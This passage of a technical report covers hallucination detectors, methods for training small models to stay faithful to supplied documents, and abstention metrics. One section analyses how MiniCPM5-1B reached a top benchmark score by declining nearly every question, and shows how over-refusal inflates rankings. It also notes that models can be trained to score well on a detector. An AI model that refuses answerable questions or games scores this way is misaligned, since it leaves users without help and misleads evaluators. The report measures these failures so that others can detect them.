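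| Judge | Ungrounded replies caught | Grounded replies wrongly rejected | All replies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | – | – | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 17% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 27% | 36% |

Gemini's overall rejection rate is close to the human rate only because the 35 bad replies it missed nearly cancel out the 42 good ones it rejected. Averaging the two judges gives a rejection rate of about 30%, further from the human rate than Gemini's alone. These two combinations of judge and prompt were the best the researchers tested, on a measure that gives equal weight to identifying good and bad replies.

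Judges also differ in strictness. In the first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro approved 87% of GPT-4o's replies to the public prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved 79%, and GPT-4o itself approved 72%. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own outputs about 3% higher on average than those of other models. This bias is much smaller than the differences in strictness, but it can still change the order of closely ranked models.

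A detector may also make the same mistakes as the model it checks. If both treat "up to 20%" as "20%", the detector will miss the error. A second detector helps only if it distinguishes the two. The risk is probably greatest when the detector and the model come from the same family or were trained on the same data.

Developers can also train a model to score well on a particular detector. Vectara's own Mockingbird 2 Echo came fifth on the company's August 2025 leaderboard, with a failure rate of 0.9%. Vectara says none of the ranked models had been trained on the detector's output, but acknowledges that this could happen in future.

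One way to improve a judge is to show it other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) describes a judge that reads a few such summaries, written by other models, before it assesses a new one. It agreed with human labels much more often than specialized detectors or a judge without examples did. However, people have to annotate summaries of every article in the test.

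### RAGTruth and balanced accuracy

To measure how often a detector is wrong, a developer needs replies in which people have marked the errors. RAGTruth (2024) is a collection of such replies, which models wrote from supplied documents. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) used a version of it split into 16,311 claims to test a detector with 4 billion parameters.

| Human verdict | Flagged by HalluGuard | Passed by HalluGuard |
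|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 984 | 282 |
| Supported | 1,396 | 13,649 |

HalluGuard gave the right verdict on 89.7% of the claims. That sounds good, but a detector that passed everything would be right 92.2% of the time, because so few claims are unsupported. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving the two kinds of claim equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of unsupported claims flagged + share of supported claims passed)

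HalluGuard flagged 77.7% of the unsupported claims and passed 90.7% of the supported ones, so its balanced accuracy is about 84%, compared with 50% for a detector that passes every claim.

A high balanced accuracy doesn't mean that most flags are right. Only 984 of HalluGuard's 2,380 flags, or 41%, were on unsupported claims.

### How HalluGuard learned to check claims

Bergeron and colleagues built HalluGuard from Qwen3 4B without using human labels for training:

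1. **Collect documents.** They sampled 250,000 English web pages and filtered them down to 86,024. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each page in one of 18 styles, so that the detector would see more than web prose.
2. **Write claims.** The same model wrote one claim per document. Half were supported, a quarter contradicted the document and a quarter added something that wasn't in it.
3. **Make preference pairs.** Qwen3 32B and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B each reasoned about the claim, gave a verdict and justified it. The larger model's response became the better one in the pair, and the smaller model's the worse one.
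4. **Filter by consensus.** The researchers dropped pairs in which the larger model's verdict didn't match the intended label, leaving 83,020. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2 then chose the better response in each pair, without knowing which was which. Only the 75,360 pairs where both chose the larger model's response remained.
5. **Train.** ORPO, a method that combines fine-tuning on the better responses with preference optimization, taught Qwen3 4B to produce a verdict and a justification.

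To check these pairs, two human annotators compared the responses in 100 of them. They agreed on 75, and in 71 of those they preferred the larger model's response.

The main test was LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 sets of human-labeled claims, including RAGTruth. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) reported a balanced accuracy of 77.1% for HalluGuard and 75.9% for GPT-4o in the version published in the *Findings of the ACL* in July 2026. The 2025 preprint reported 75.7% for HalluGuard, 73.8% for Qwen3 4B before training, and 77.4% for MiniCheck, an existing 7-billion-parameter detector.

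So a small model can check claims roughly as well as GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. But the training added only about two points in the preprint, and the effect varied by dataset. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, balanced accuracy rose from 68.9% to 80.1%. On RAGTruth it barely changed, from 83.7% to 84.0%, and on one set of news summaries it fell from 64.9% to 61.1%. A developer who wants to check summaries should test the untrained model as well.

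The preprint also reports results with parts of the method removed or replaced. Without the consensus filter, balanced accuracy was 75.3%, so that step contributed little. Turning off reasoning lowered it to 67.6%. Replacing ORPO with supervised fine-tuning alone lowered it to 48.1%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Bergeron and colleagues count any response in the wrong format as an error, so part of that drop may reflect badly formatted output rather than incorrect judgments.

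### Correcting a measured rate

Let h be the true share of unsupported claims, s the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags, and f the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake. The share of all claims flagged is then

measured rate = h × s + (1 − h) × f

On RAGTruth, 7.8% of the claims were unsupported. HalluGuard flagged 77.7% of the unsupported claims (s) and 9.3% of the supported ones (f), so it flagged 14.6% of all claims, nearly twice the true share. With the same f, a model that never hallucinated would still have a measured hallucination rate of 9.3%.

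The same errors make models look more alike than they are. If one model's true rate is 2% and another's is 10%, HalluGuard would measure them at about 11% and 16%. The second model's rate would appear to be about 1.5 times the first's, when it is actually five times as high.

Solving the formula for h gives the correction:

h = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

For RAGTruth, this is (14.6 − 9.3) / (77.7 − 9.3), or 7.8%. This equals the true rate, because s and f come from the same claims. They may differ on other documents or another model's replies. If the false-alarm rate were 12%, for example, a measured rate of 14.6% would mean a true rate of only about 4%. A negative result is a clear sign that the error rates don't carry over.

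Estimating s and f takes a lot of human work. If 8% of claims are unsupported, a developer would have to check about 900 claims by hand to find the 70 unsupported ones needed to estimate s with a standard error of 5 points. But those 900 checks are already enough to estimate the model's true rate of unsupported claims with a standard error of about one point, without any detector. The correction is most useful when the same error rates apply to several versions of a model and the developer checks a small new sample by hand for each version.

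Errors also build up when a grader combines its verdicts on individual claims into a score for the whole reply. If a reply contains six supported claims and each has an independent 9.3% chance of a false alarm, the reply has a 44% chance of at least one. A developer who wants a reply-level score should measure the detector's error rates on whole replies.

### When the document lacks the answer

If someone asks who is paying for the library's roof, the faithful reply is that the notice doesn't include this.

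To score such questions, a developer needs to know which ones the document can answer. *GaRAGe*, by Ribeiro, Blloshmi and colleagues, provides this for 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 human-annotated retrieved passages. The model should use only the relevant passages, or decline if they are insufficient. Models tested on it tended to summarize too much of the supplied text instead of keeping to the relevant passages. Developers should report the share of unanswerable questions the model declined alongside the share of answerable questions it answered correctly.

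Vectara instead excludes refusals from its failure rate. Its prompt gives the model a fixed sentence to use when it can't summarize an article, and a separate answer rate gives the share of articles it summarized. Excluding refusals can matter even when they are rare. Suppose a model summarizes 95% of the articles and fails on 4% of those. If it would have failed on every article it declined, its failure rate on the full set would be 8.8%.

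A refusal can also be unfaithful. "The notice doesn't give a reopening date" is a false claim about the library notice, but a grader may not treat it as a claim. The sentence-by-sentence prompt that Jacovi and colleagues tested lists disclaimers among the sentences that need no evidence. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, the judges who decided whether a reply addressed the request saw the request but not the document, so they couldn't check whether information the reply called missing was actually there.

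### Short and copied replies

The reply "The library will close on March 3" scores 100% whether the scoring is by claim, by sentence or by whole reply, although it leaves out most of the notice. Copying the whole notice also scores 100%. Vectara acknowledges that a program that copied and pasted from the document would get a perfect score, and recommends using its test alongside others that measure the quality of the summary. The newer limit of 20% of the article's length prevents a model from copying the whole article, but not from copying a few sentences.

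FACTS Grounding disqualifies vague replies, which catches the worst cases. A more precise method is to list the facts a good reply needs and count how many it contains. Cheng and colleagues do this for questions about images, with people writing the list of essential facts for each question. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (65% of replies compared with 59%) but covered the essential facts less often (60% compared with 68%).

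For the library notice, the list might include the closing date, the reopening date, where to return books, and the waived fines. The one-sentence summary covers one of these items, while the four-sentence summary covers all four but includes the unsupported claim about the town hall's hours.

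## Training a model to keep to a supplied document

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search tool picks passages from a collection of documents to supply facts a small model lacks. Giving small models a passage containing the answer roughly doubled their accuracy in the NanoKnow tests described earlier, but a model still has to use the passage and recognize when it doesn't contain enough information to answer the question.

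### What still goes wrong

A model may answer from what it learned in training even when the supplied document contradicts it. Suppose the document is a TV manual stating that the set turns itself off after six hours without use, but the figure is four in many manuals the model was trained on. The model may still answer "four hours".

A model may also fill gaps in the supplied document. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models abstained less when given retrieved passages, and often hallucinated instead of abstaining when the passages were insufficient. The smallest model tested, Gemma 27B, struggled with insufficient passages.

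The search tool can also return the wrong passage or rank the right one too low. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a test on public health questions, faithfulness dropped sharply as the relevant passage moved down the prompt. The best model passed the faithfulness check on only 64% of its replies. That check is stricter than most, because a reply could fail for including retrieved guidance that the question didn't call for.

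*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports much worse results. Given a passage containing the answer, Qwen2.5 7B still answered only 14.6% of the questions it couldn't answer alone, and it then failed on 41.6% of those it had answered correctly alone. Most of the failed replies had nothing to do with the passage, and 24% were refusals.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Pandey chose passages by searching a 2% sample of Wikipedia for the text of the answer, so a passage might contain the answer's text without answering the question. If the question is which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, any passage that mentions Denmark would qualify, even one that never mentions Jutland, and a refusal could then be the faithful reply. The scoring also required an exact match, so a full sentence naming Canberra as Australia's capital counted as wrong. Accepting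 such answers raises the 14.6% to about 21%.

### Answering questions about a television

In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Ashley Lewis and colleagues tested whether training could reduce these errors in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used 684 questions that professional annotators had written about a Samsung TV manual, each paired with a section of the manual. They split these into 534 for training, 100 for development and 50 for testing.

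They also took questions from online forums, such as what the return policy is, and had GPT-4o pick the most relevant section of the manual for each. Only 26% of the forum questions in the development set were answerable from the manual, so they were a good test of what a model does when the text lacks the answer.

The annotators had written questions but no answers, so the researchers had Llama 3 8B answer the training questions from the manual. They then made several versions of the training set. In one, Lewis corrected the answers by hand. In another, GPT-4o labeled each answer's errors and rewrote faulty answers with as few changes as possible. Llama 3 70B did the same task badly, and a model trained on its version scored lower than one trained on the uncorrected answers.

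Language models wrote both the questions and the answers for the synthetic training sets. The researchers had Llama 3 8B write two question-answer pairs for each of the 208 manual sections that the training questions referred to, making 416 pairs. GPT-4o wrote another 416 pairs from the same sections. Training Llama 3 on its own pairs is called self-training, and training it on a stronger model's pairs is called knowledge distillation. GPT-4o cleaned both sets, so the self-trained model also depended on it.

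A final version added 100 unanswerable examples to Llama's own pairs. The researchers copied 100 training questions, replaced each correct section with a random one, and had Llama 3 write a reply. When a question about selecting Dynamic mode was paired with a passage on video compression, Llama 3 wrote that the section has no information about selecting Dynamic mode. This reply shows the user that the model interpreted the question correctly but didn't find the answer. Each of these questions also appears in the training set with its correct section, so the model has to use the section to determine whether to answer.

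The researchers used GPT-4o mini to check the replies to the 50 regular test questions claim by claim. The usual software first splits a reply into sentences, but the researchers removed that step because it garbled numbered lists and produced claims such as "The PIN number is 5". Three linguistics PhD students also labeled replies to 100 questions, half regular and half from the forums. They chose from eight labels, including hallucination, partial answer, and appropriate or mistaken "I don't know". The researchers used the majority label, or the most serious error if all three students disagreed.

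| Model | Claims supported | Replies with hallucinations, out of 100 | Good replies, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 90.8% | 13 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 9 | 88 |
| Annotators' questions, answers cleaned by hand | 88.1% | 14 | 69 |
| Annotators' questions, answers cleaned by GPT-4o | 89.7% | 13 | 70 |
| GPT-4o's pairs (distillation) | 91.2% | 9 | 78 |
| Llama's own pairs (self-training) | 92.1% | 7 | 82 |
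| Llama's own pairs plus 100 unanswerable | 94.6% | 6 | 91 |

"Good" includes appropriate abstentions. Training on the annotators' questions didn't help, however the answers were cleaned. The synthetic questions were less varied and more predictable to Llama 3, which may have made it easier to learn to answer from the text.

Hallucinations fell from 13 to 7 with the synthetic pairs, which was most of the total drop. The unanswerable examples mainly improved how the model abstained. Before those were added, some replies were misleading, like one in the development set that answered a question about HDR 10 support with "No, this document does not mention HDR 10". The final model never declined a question that the section could answer. Its replies to the regular questions averaged 42 words, against 29 for the untrained model, so it didn't reduce errors by writing less.

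The increase in good replies from 75 to 91 is statistically significant. The evidence for a drop in hallucinations, from 13 to 6, is weaker. If the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time.

### Why self-training matched distillation

Lewis and colleagues suggest that exposure bias canceled out the advantage of using training pairs from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B. Exposure bias arises because a model predicts each token from correct preceding text during fine-tuning, but in use continues its own text, where an early mistake can lead to more. Training on text that resembles the model's own output should narrow the gap between training and use.

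To test the idea, they measured the perplexity of every pair, which is how unexpected the text is to the untrained Llama 3. A perplexity of 13 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones. They then calculated

difference = perplexity of GPT-4o's pair − perplexity of Llama's pair

They ranked the manual sections by this difference and built two mixed training sets, each half from GPT-4o and half from Llama. The "best blend" used GPT-4o's pairs where the difference was smallest and Llama's where it was largest. The "worst blend" did the opposite. They tested the models on the annotators' 534 questions, which none of the models had trained on.

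| Training pairs | Claims supported |
|---|---|
| Worst blend | 88.3% |
| All from Llama | 88.8% |
| All from GPT-4o | 89.6% |
| Best blend | 91.0% |

Only the difference between the best and worst blends was significant (p = 0.001). This difference is good evidence that familiar examples make better training data, and a developer could use perplexity to choose between candidate pairs.

The test is weaker evidence for why self-training matched distillation. It didn't measure exposure bias, the build-up of mistakes as the model writes. GPT-4o's questions were also almost as familiar as Llama's, with an average perplexity of 13.4, compared with 13.0 for Llama's and 15.3 for the annotators'.

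One simpler explanation is that GPT-4o cleaned both sets, which would have removed many of Llama's mistakes. Another is that Llama had little to learn from GPT-4o, which supported only 2.4 points more of its claims than the untrained Llama 3 on this task. *Self-Training for the Win!* (2025), Ohio State University's post announcing the paper, says that reducing exposure bias "looks like the explanation", but the paper calls this a conjecture, which fits the evidence better.

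### Learning from corrupted summaries

Lewis and colleagues showed their model only good replies. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, also trained models on bad ones. Their method starts with reference summaries and adds errors to make preference pairs:

1. **Swap facts.** A program finds names, dates and other entities in the summary, and a language model replaces them with similar but false values.
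2. **Add unsupported details.** Llama 3.1 8B paraphrases one or more sentences, with instructions to enrich them with relevant details.
3. **Make the pair.** The original summary becomes the better reply and the corrupted one the worse reply.

For the library notice in the previous section, "The library will close on March 3 for a new roof" might become "The library will close on March 5 for a new roof after months of leaks". The rest of the sentence stays the same because if the bad summaries also differed in style, the model could learn to prefer a style over faithful content.

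The researchers trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 with direct preference optimization, the method used for phi-4, and compared them with models fine-tuned only on the reference summaries. GPT-4o graded the models' summaries statement by statement. To test this grader, the researchers ran it on summaries that people had labeled. On average, it rated 97% of statements as supported in summaries without hallucinations and 81% in summaries with hallucinations.

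| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on references | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 72% | 73% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 81% | 84% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95% | 96% | 96% |

The gain from preference training shrank from 5 points to 1 as the models got larger, but the larger models had fewer errors to remove. At every size, preference training cut unsupported statements by about a fifth to a quarter. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning disappeared for the 3B and 7B models. Model size also mattered more than training, since the untrained 3B model was more faithful than the trained 1.5B one.

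The result for the smallest model is uncertain. Another table in the paper gives its untrained score as 74%, which would reduce the gain to 3 points, and the trained model's score has a standard deviation of 4 points. GPT-4o's ratings of completeness, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose slightly for the 0.5B model and stayed about the same for the 1.5B model, so these two models didn't become more faithful by leaving things out.

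Lakara and colleagues also varied the errors added to the bad summaries, using the 0.5B model.

| Errors in the worse reply | Statements supported |
|---|---|
| None added | 73% |
| Swapped facts | 71% |
| Swapped facts, many sentences paraphrased | 71% |
| Swapped facts, one sentence paraphrased | 77% |
| Swapped facts, both levels of paraphrasing | 74% |

Swapping facts didn't help unless one sentence was also paraphrased. Heavier paraphrasing removed the benefit, perhaps because the two summaries then differed in too many other ways. The experiment didn't test paraphrasing without swapped facts, so it is unclear whether the swaps contributed anything. The standard deviation was about 4 points, so the ranking could also change if the experiment were repeated.

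Training with three corrupted summaries per reference, in which one sentence, half the sentences or all of them were paraphrased, worked no better than training with one. Lakara and colleagues suggest that the extra versions blur the distinction the model should learn. Using one lightly corrupted version per summary also costs a developer the least.

### Correcting the answer afterward

A developer can train another small model to correct the answers and leave the model that writes them unchanged. Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) did this in *FRED* for questions about financial reports, where answers depend on tables as well as text.

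Several language models inserted errors into correct answers from two existing datasets, FinQA and TAT-QA. The errors were of six types: wrong numbers, wrong times, wrong entities, wrong relations (such as "increased" for "decreased"), contradictions and unverifiable statements. In one answer about interest on bonds due in September 2018, the inserted errors changed the date to August 2008 and added a claim that the money had funded "confidential environmental initiatives". A program discarded examples where the inserted errors had broken the format or changed other text.

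The model being trained receives the source and an answer that may contain errors. It has to return the answer with each error marked, a correction for wrong details, and a label on any statement the source can't confirm. About a third of the examples contain no errors, so the model also learns to leave correct answers alone.

The table shows results after training on 36,000 examples. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. The last two columns give the accuracy of the corrected answers according to two graders, which rated the uncorrected answers about 40% accurate.

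| Model | F1, any error | F1, wrong numbers | Accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo as grader | Accuracy, o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 mini (4B) | 88.3 | 51.1 | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.7 | 48.2 | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 91.1 | 57.7 | 72.9% | 82.5% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 97.5 | 86.0 | 91.4% | 84.6% |
| OpenAI o3, not fine-tuned | 90.3 | 52.2 | 91.0% | 94.5% |

The 4B models detected whether an answer contained an error about as well as the much larger o3, but they were weak at identifying wrong numbers, which may be the errors that matter most in a financial answer. Phi-4 was much better at finding wrong numbers, though o3's corrected answers scored at least as well as Phi-4's with most graders.

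These scores come from answers with inserted errors, made by the same procedure as the training data. A model's natural mistakes may be harder to spot, and they are probably rarer, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. If the test set had the same mix as the training set, Phi-4 mini's results imply that it flagged about 26% of the correct answers. In an application where 10% of answers contain errors, about one in four of its flags would then be right, compared with about three in four for Phi-4. HalluGuard, the claim checker described earlier, has the same problem with false alarms, but a corrector can also replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

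### Comparing the three methods

The TV manual method needs the least data. It used 516 examples and no human-written questions or answers, although GPT-4o had to clean the replies. The TrueBrief method can generate its bad summaries with an 8B model but needs good summaries to start from. The finance method needs thousands of answers already known to be correct. Increasing its training set from 8,000 to 36,000 examples improved Phi-4 mini's F1 from 83.8 to 88.3. The method also adds a second model to the application, which uses memory and delays each answer, but it can correct answers from a commercial model that the developer can't retrain.

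The methods also miss different errors. Four of the six remaining hallucinations from the TV model were on forum questions, where the manual usually lacked the answer. Training on the TrueBrief pairs doesn't teach a model to decline a request the source can't answer, and the pairs don't directly cover subtler mistakes, such as turning "up to 20%" into "20%". The finance correctors check for errors in what an answer says, so they don't catch important facts it leaves out.

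None of the three studies shows that the gains carry over to other kinds of documents. The forum questions were new, but they were about the same TV manual. Tan and colleagues also got good results on Wikipedia passages, but only after training separate models on them.

In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B for bank customer service, then tested it on 150 public questions about company filings. Training raised its F1 from 0.249 to 0.284, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.238. But the training data included 16,773 questions about filings of the same kind, so the result is better evidence that the gains carry over to new questions than to new types of document.

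### How many questions should have no answer

The same study gives the best evidence on what share of training examples should be unanswerable. Katerenchuk and colleagues tried shares from 10% to 30%, in steps of two percentage points, and found that 22% worked best. Above 26%, the model declined too many questions that it could answer. In the TV manual study, the 100 unanswerable examples made up 19% of the training set.

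The 22% figure needs careful interpretation. Of the 98,648 examples in the full training set, 17,795 (18%) were unanswerable. All of these came in the second of two training stages, where they made up 46% of the examples. Training on all the examples at once worked badly. The model declined 47% of the test questions, and only 39% of those refusals were correct.

The reported refusals are also hard to reconcile. That model's correct refusals imply that at least 47 of the 258 test questions were unanswerable, but the model trained in stages correctly declined only about 19. Yet a model that almost never declined had an F1 of 0.97, which suggests far fewer unanswerable questions. A developer should therefore treat 20% as a starting point and test other shares.

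### Building the training set

1. **Split the documents.** Set some whole documents aside for testing, because new questions about a familiar manual don't show whether the training carries over. Divide the rest into sections of a few hundred words.
2. **Write questions the way users do.** Katerenchuk and colleagues had a model shorten formal questions into ones like "min credit score for mortgage".
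3. **Have the model being trained write the answers.** Give it only the correct section. Then use a stronger model to remove unsupported claims, and check a sample by hand.
4. **Add distracting passages.** Katerenchuk and colleagues mixed the correct passage with three to seven others on similar topics and varied its position, so that the model couldn't rely on the first one.
5. **Change some facts.** Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, built 99,094 examples by replacing the answer in a passage with another name or value of the same type. The model then has to use the text, because its memory gives the wrong answer.
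6. **Add unanswerable questions.** Use random sections to imitate failed searches. Also include sections on the right topic that lack the answer, since these are harder to recognize. Reuse questions that appear elsewhere with the correct section, and write replies that name what is missing.
7. **Train and adjust.** Fine-tune with shares of about 10%, 20% and 30% unanswerable questions and compare the results on the test documents. For a model under about 2 billion parameters, preference pairs with lightly corrupted answers may help further.

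The table shows how one question about a TV could appear in a set of 1,000 examples. The counts are only an illustration.

| Type of example | Number | Supplied text | Reply to "When does the TV turn itself off?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 700 | The correct section, among similar ones | After four hours without use |
| Changed fact | 100 | The same section, with "4 hours" changed to "6 hours" | After six hours without use |
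| Missing detail | 100 | The same section, without the line on automatic power-off | This section covers saving energy but doesn't say when the TV turns itself off |
| Failed search | 100 | A section on picture distortion | I can't find anything about automatic power-off in this section |

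## Checking that a good score is not blanket refusal

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. MiniCPM5-1B is an open model that the lab OpenBMB released in May, and with about 1 billion parameters it was one of the smallest on the list. Its net score was −1, while other models under 2 billion parameters scored between −70 and −89, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026).

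### What MiniCPM5-1B's score consists of

These two rounded figures are enough to put a limit on the model's accuracy. A hallucination rate that rounds to 1% is below 1.5%, so the model gave wrong answers to fewer than 1.5% of all the questions. A net score that rounds to −1 is −0.5 or lower. Therefore

accuracy = wrong share + net score < 1.5% − 0.5% = 1%

MiniCPM5-1B answered at most about 60 of the 6,000 questions correctly and 90 wrongly, and declined nearly all the rest. Because the reported figures are rounded, anywhere from zero to about 40% of its answers could have been correct.

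Artificial Analysis called abstaining "the more honest posture" and said the benchmark was right to credit it. OpenBMB, the model's developer, was more cautious. When a user on the model-sharing site Hugging Face asked whether the result was a mistake, OpenBMB replied that many of the questions are beyond a 1B model, which can get a high non-hallucination rate by refusing often. It said the rate therefore has to be read together with the answer rate, accuracy and other tests. For this reason, it had left the rate out of the claims in its README.

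A user who asks for the heating value of coal coke is better off with "I don't know" than with a false number. But Artificial Analysis chose questions that are hard for the best models, so a 1B model that declines nearly all of them gets the same score whether it recognizes its ignorance or would decline almost any factual question.

The training details don't show whether the good score comes from blanket refusal. According to OpenBMB's model card, the developers used reinforcement learning to train separate teacher models for mathematics, code, closed-book questions, writing and related subjects. The final model then wrote its own replies and learned to match the teachers' token probabilities. The data included the trivia-style question sets TriviaQA and NQ-Open. The model card doesn't give the reward for the closed-book teacher, so it is unclear whether abstaining was rewarded.

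The prompt may also have contributed. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes a line encouraging models to admit when they don't know, and Moon's experiments showed that small models can respond strongly to such a line. OpenBMB has published the model from before reinforcement learning, so a researcher could run the same questions on both versions to find out which stage introduced the abstentions.

### How abstaining raised its overall ranking

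MiniCPM5-1B also scored 17.9 on the Intelligence Index, the highest of any open model with up to 1 billion parameters. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that version 4 of the index gave accuracy and the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience a weight of 6.25% each. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced new weights on June 16, so the old ones still applied in May. The model's non-hallucination rate of 99% therefore earned it 6.2 points (99% of 6.25), just over a third of its total.

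The effect on comparisons is larger. OpenBMB's previous small model, MiniCPM-V 4.6 1.3B, scored 12.7 on the index and −85 on AA-Omniscience. A net score of −85 requires a hallucination rate of at least 85%, so the old model earned at most about 0.9 index points from the two AA-Omniscience components. The new model earned at least 5.2 points more from them, which is as large as its lead on the whole index. The two models were therefore about level on the other nine tests taken together, although Artificial Analysis described the lead as a 5-point increase in intelligence.

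Version 4.1 of the index reduced the weight of the non-hallucination rate to 4%, so a model that abstained on every question would get 4 points for it. Under the later version 4.3.2, the best MiniCPM5-1B variant, which reasons before answering, scores 9, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro*.

MiniCPM5-1B no longer has the lowest hallucination rate on the current question set, version 1.1. The three lowest rates that Artificial Analysis lists are 4%, 11% and 14%, all from other models. This doesn't necessarily mean that MiniCPM5-1B got worse, because Artificial Analysis may not have run it on the new questions. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-1B* lists seven results for the reasoning variant, and AA-Omniscience isn't among them.

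### Checks on the answers

The hypothetical small model from the discussion of scoring has a 90% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, a 40% chance on each of another 200 and a 5% chance on each of the other 700. Suppose a developer trains it to abstain in two different ways, producing models A and B.

| | Before training | Model A | Model B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 205 | 170 | 60 | 0 |
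| Wrong | 795 | 130 | 20 | 0 |
| Declined | 0 | 700 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| Net score | −59 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Answer rate | 100% | 30% | 8% | 0% |
| Accuracy among answers given | 21% | 57% | 75% | – |

Models A and B have the same net score, but B has a much lower hallucination rate. The simplest metric to add is the answer rate, which shows that B answers only 8% of the questions. A low answer rate isn't a fault in itself, because a model that knows only 8% of the answers should decline the rest.

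Accuracy on the questions a model answers shows whether it selects them better than chance. The untrained model was right 21% of the time, so if B had declined questions at random, about 21% of its answers would still have been correct. B's answers were correct 75% of the time, which rules out random refusal.

OpenBMB's next model, MiniCPM5-2B, illustrates both checks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it attempted 29% of the AA-Omniscience questions, with 8% accuracy, a non-hallucination rate of 78% and a net score of −12. So it answered about 20% of the questions incorrectly, and about 28% of its answers were correct. In the same comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B had 16% accuracy and a net score of −53, so about 19% of its answers were correct. If the Qwen model had declined questions at random until it attempted only 29%, it would have answered about 5% of all the questions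 correctly, compared with 8% for MiniCPM5-2B. This suggests that MiniCPM5-2B, which knows less, is at least somewhat selective about what it answers. For Liquid AI's LFM2.5-8B-A1B, the share of answers that were correct rose from 8% to 21% between versions, so its gain didn't come from blanket refusal either.

Neither check shows how many good answers the model withheld. For that, a developer needs questions the model could answer before training.

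### Over-refusal on known questions

The over-refusal rate is the share of those questions that the trained model declines:

over-refusal rate = known questions declined / all known questions

In the example, the known questions are the 100 that the untrained model gets right 90% of the time. Model A answers all of them. Model B answers 60 of them and 20 of the other 900, so it gets about 60 right and 20 wrong. Its over-refusal rate is 40%, even though three quarters of its answers are correct.

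The refusal rate on known questions is hard to interpret without the rate on the other questions. Model B declines 40% of the known questions and 98% of the rest, a gap of 58 percentage points. A model that declined 40% of both would have the same over-refusal rate, but its refusals would not depend on whether it could answer the question. Its gap would be zero, as would the gap for a model that always abstains.

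The labels have to come from the model before abstention training, and the prompt should require an answer. Labels from the trained model would hide over-refusal, because a question it always declines would count as unknown. The developer can then ask the trained model the questions it declined, again requiring an answer. If it gets most of them right, it is declining questions it can still answer. If it gets them wrong, training may have damaged its knowledge, which a milder abstention reward won't restore.

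Some of the known questions should be easy and of the kind users ask, such as questions about capitals and well-known authors. AA-Omniscience contains few questions a 1B model can answer, so it can't supply the known questions. TriviaQA could, but MiniCPM5-1B was trained on TriviaQA questions, so a fair test of that model would need new ones.

### Error at different answer rates

Models A and B are hard to compare because one answers 300 questions and the other 80. A curve solves this by showing the error rate among answers at every answer rate. To draw it, a developer follows four steps:

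1. Have the model answer every question, and grade the answers.
2. Give each question a confidence score, for example from agreement between repeated answers or from a probe.
3. Sort the questions from most to least confident.
4. Calculate the share of wrong answers among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on.

For the hypothetical model, a perfect ranking would put the 100 questions with a 90% chance first.

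| Answer rate | Error with the best ranking | Error with a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 30% | 43% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

Model A answers 30% of the questions and gets 43% of those answers wrong, which is the lowest error rate its knowledge allows at that answer rate. Model B answers 8% and gets 25% of those wrong, when an error rate of 10% was possible. So B makes fewer errors per answer but is worse at choosing which questions to answer. If A answered only its best 80 questions, it would give more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than B.

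A developer can also compare models trained with different abstention rewards, with each model giving one data point. The following figures are calculated from Jha and colleagues' medical results for Qwen3 4B, described earlier.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer rate | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 93% | 29% |
| −0.5 | 100% | 39% |
| −0.25 | 93% | 36% |
| 0 | 83% | 33% |
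| 0.3 | 58% | 18% |

Among the trained models, those that answer fewer questions get a smaller share of their answers wrong. If the extra abstentions were random, that error rate would stay near 39%. But the untrained model had a lower error rate than the trained model with the same answer rate (29% compared with 36%). With test sets of about 100 questions, that difference could be chance, but net scores alone would not show it.

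### The model that always abstains

A model should also score higher than a program that prints "I don't know" every time. That program scores zero whatever the penalty c for a wrong answer, so a model beats it only when its accuracy on the questions it answers is above c/(1 + c), the threshold given earlier for a single answer.

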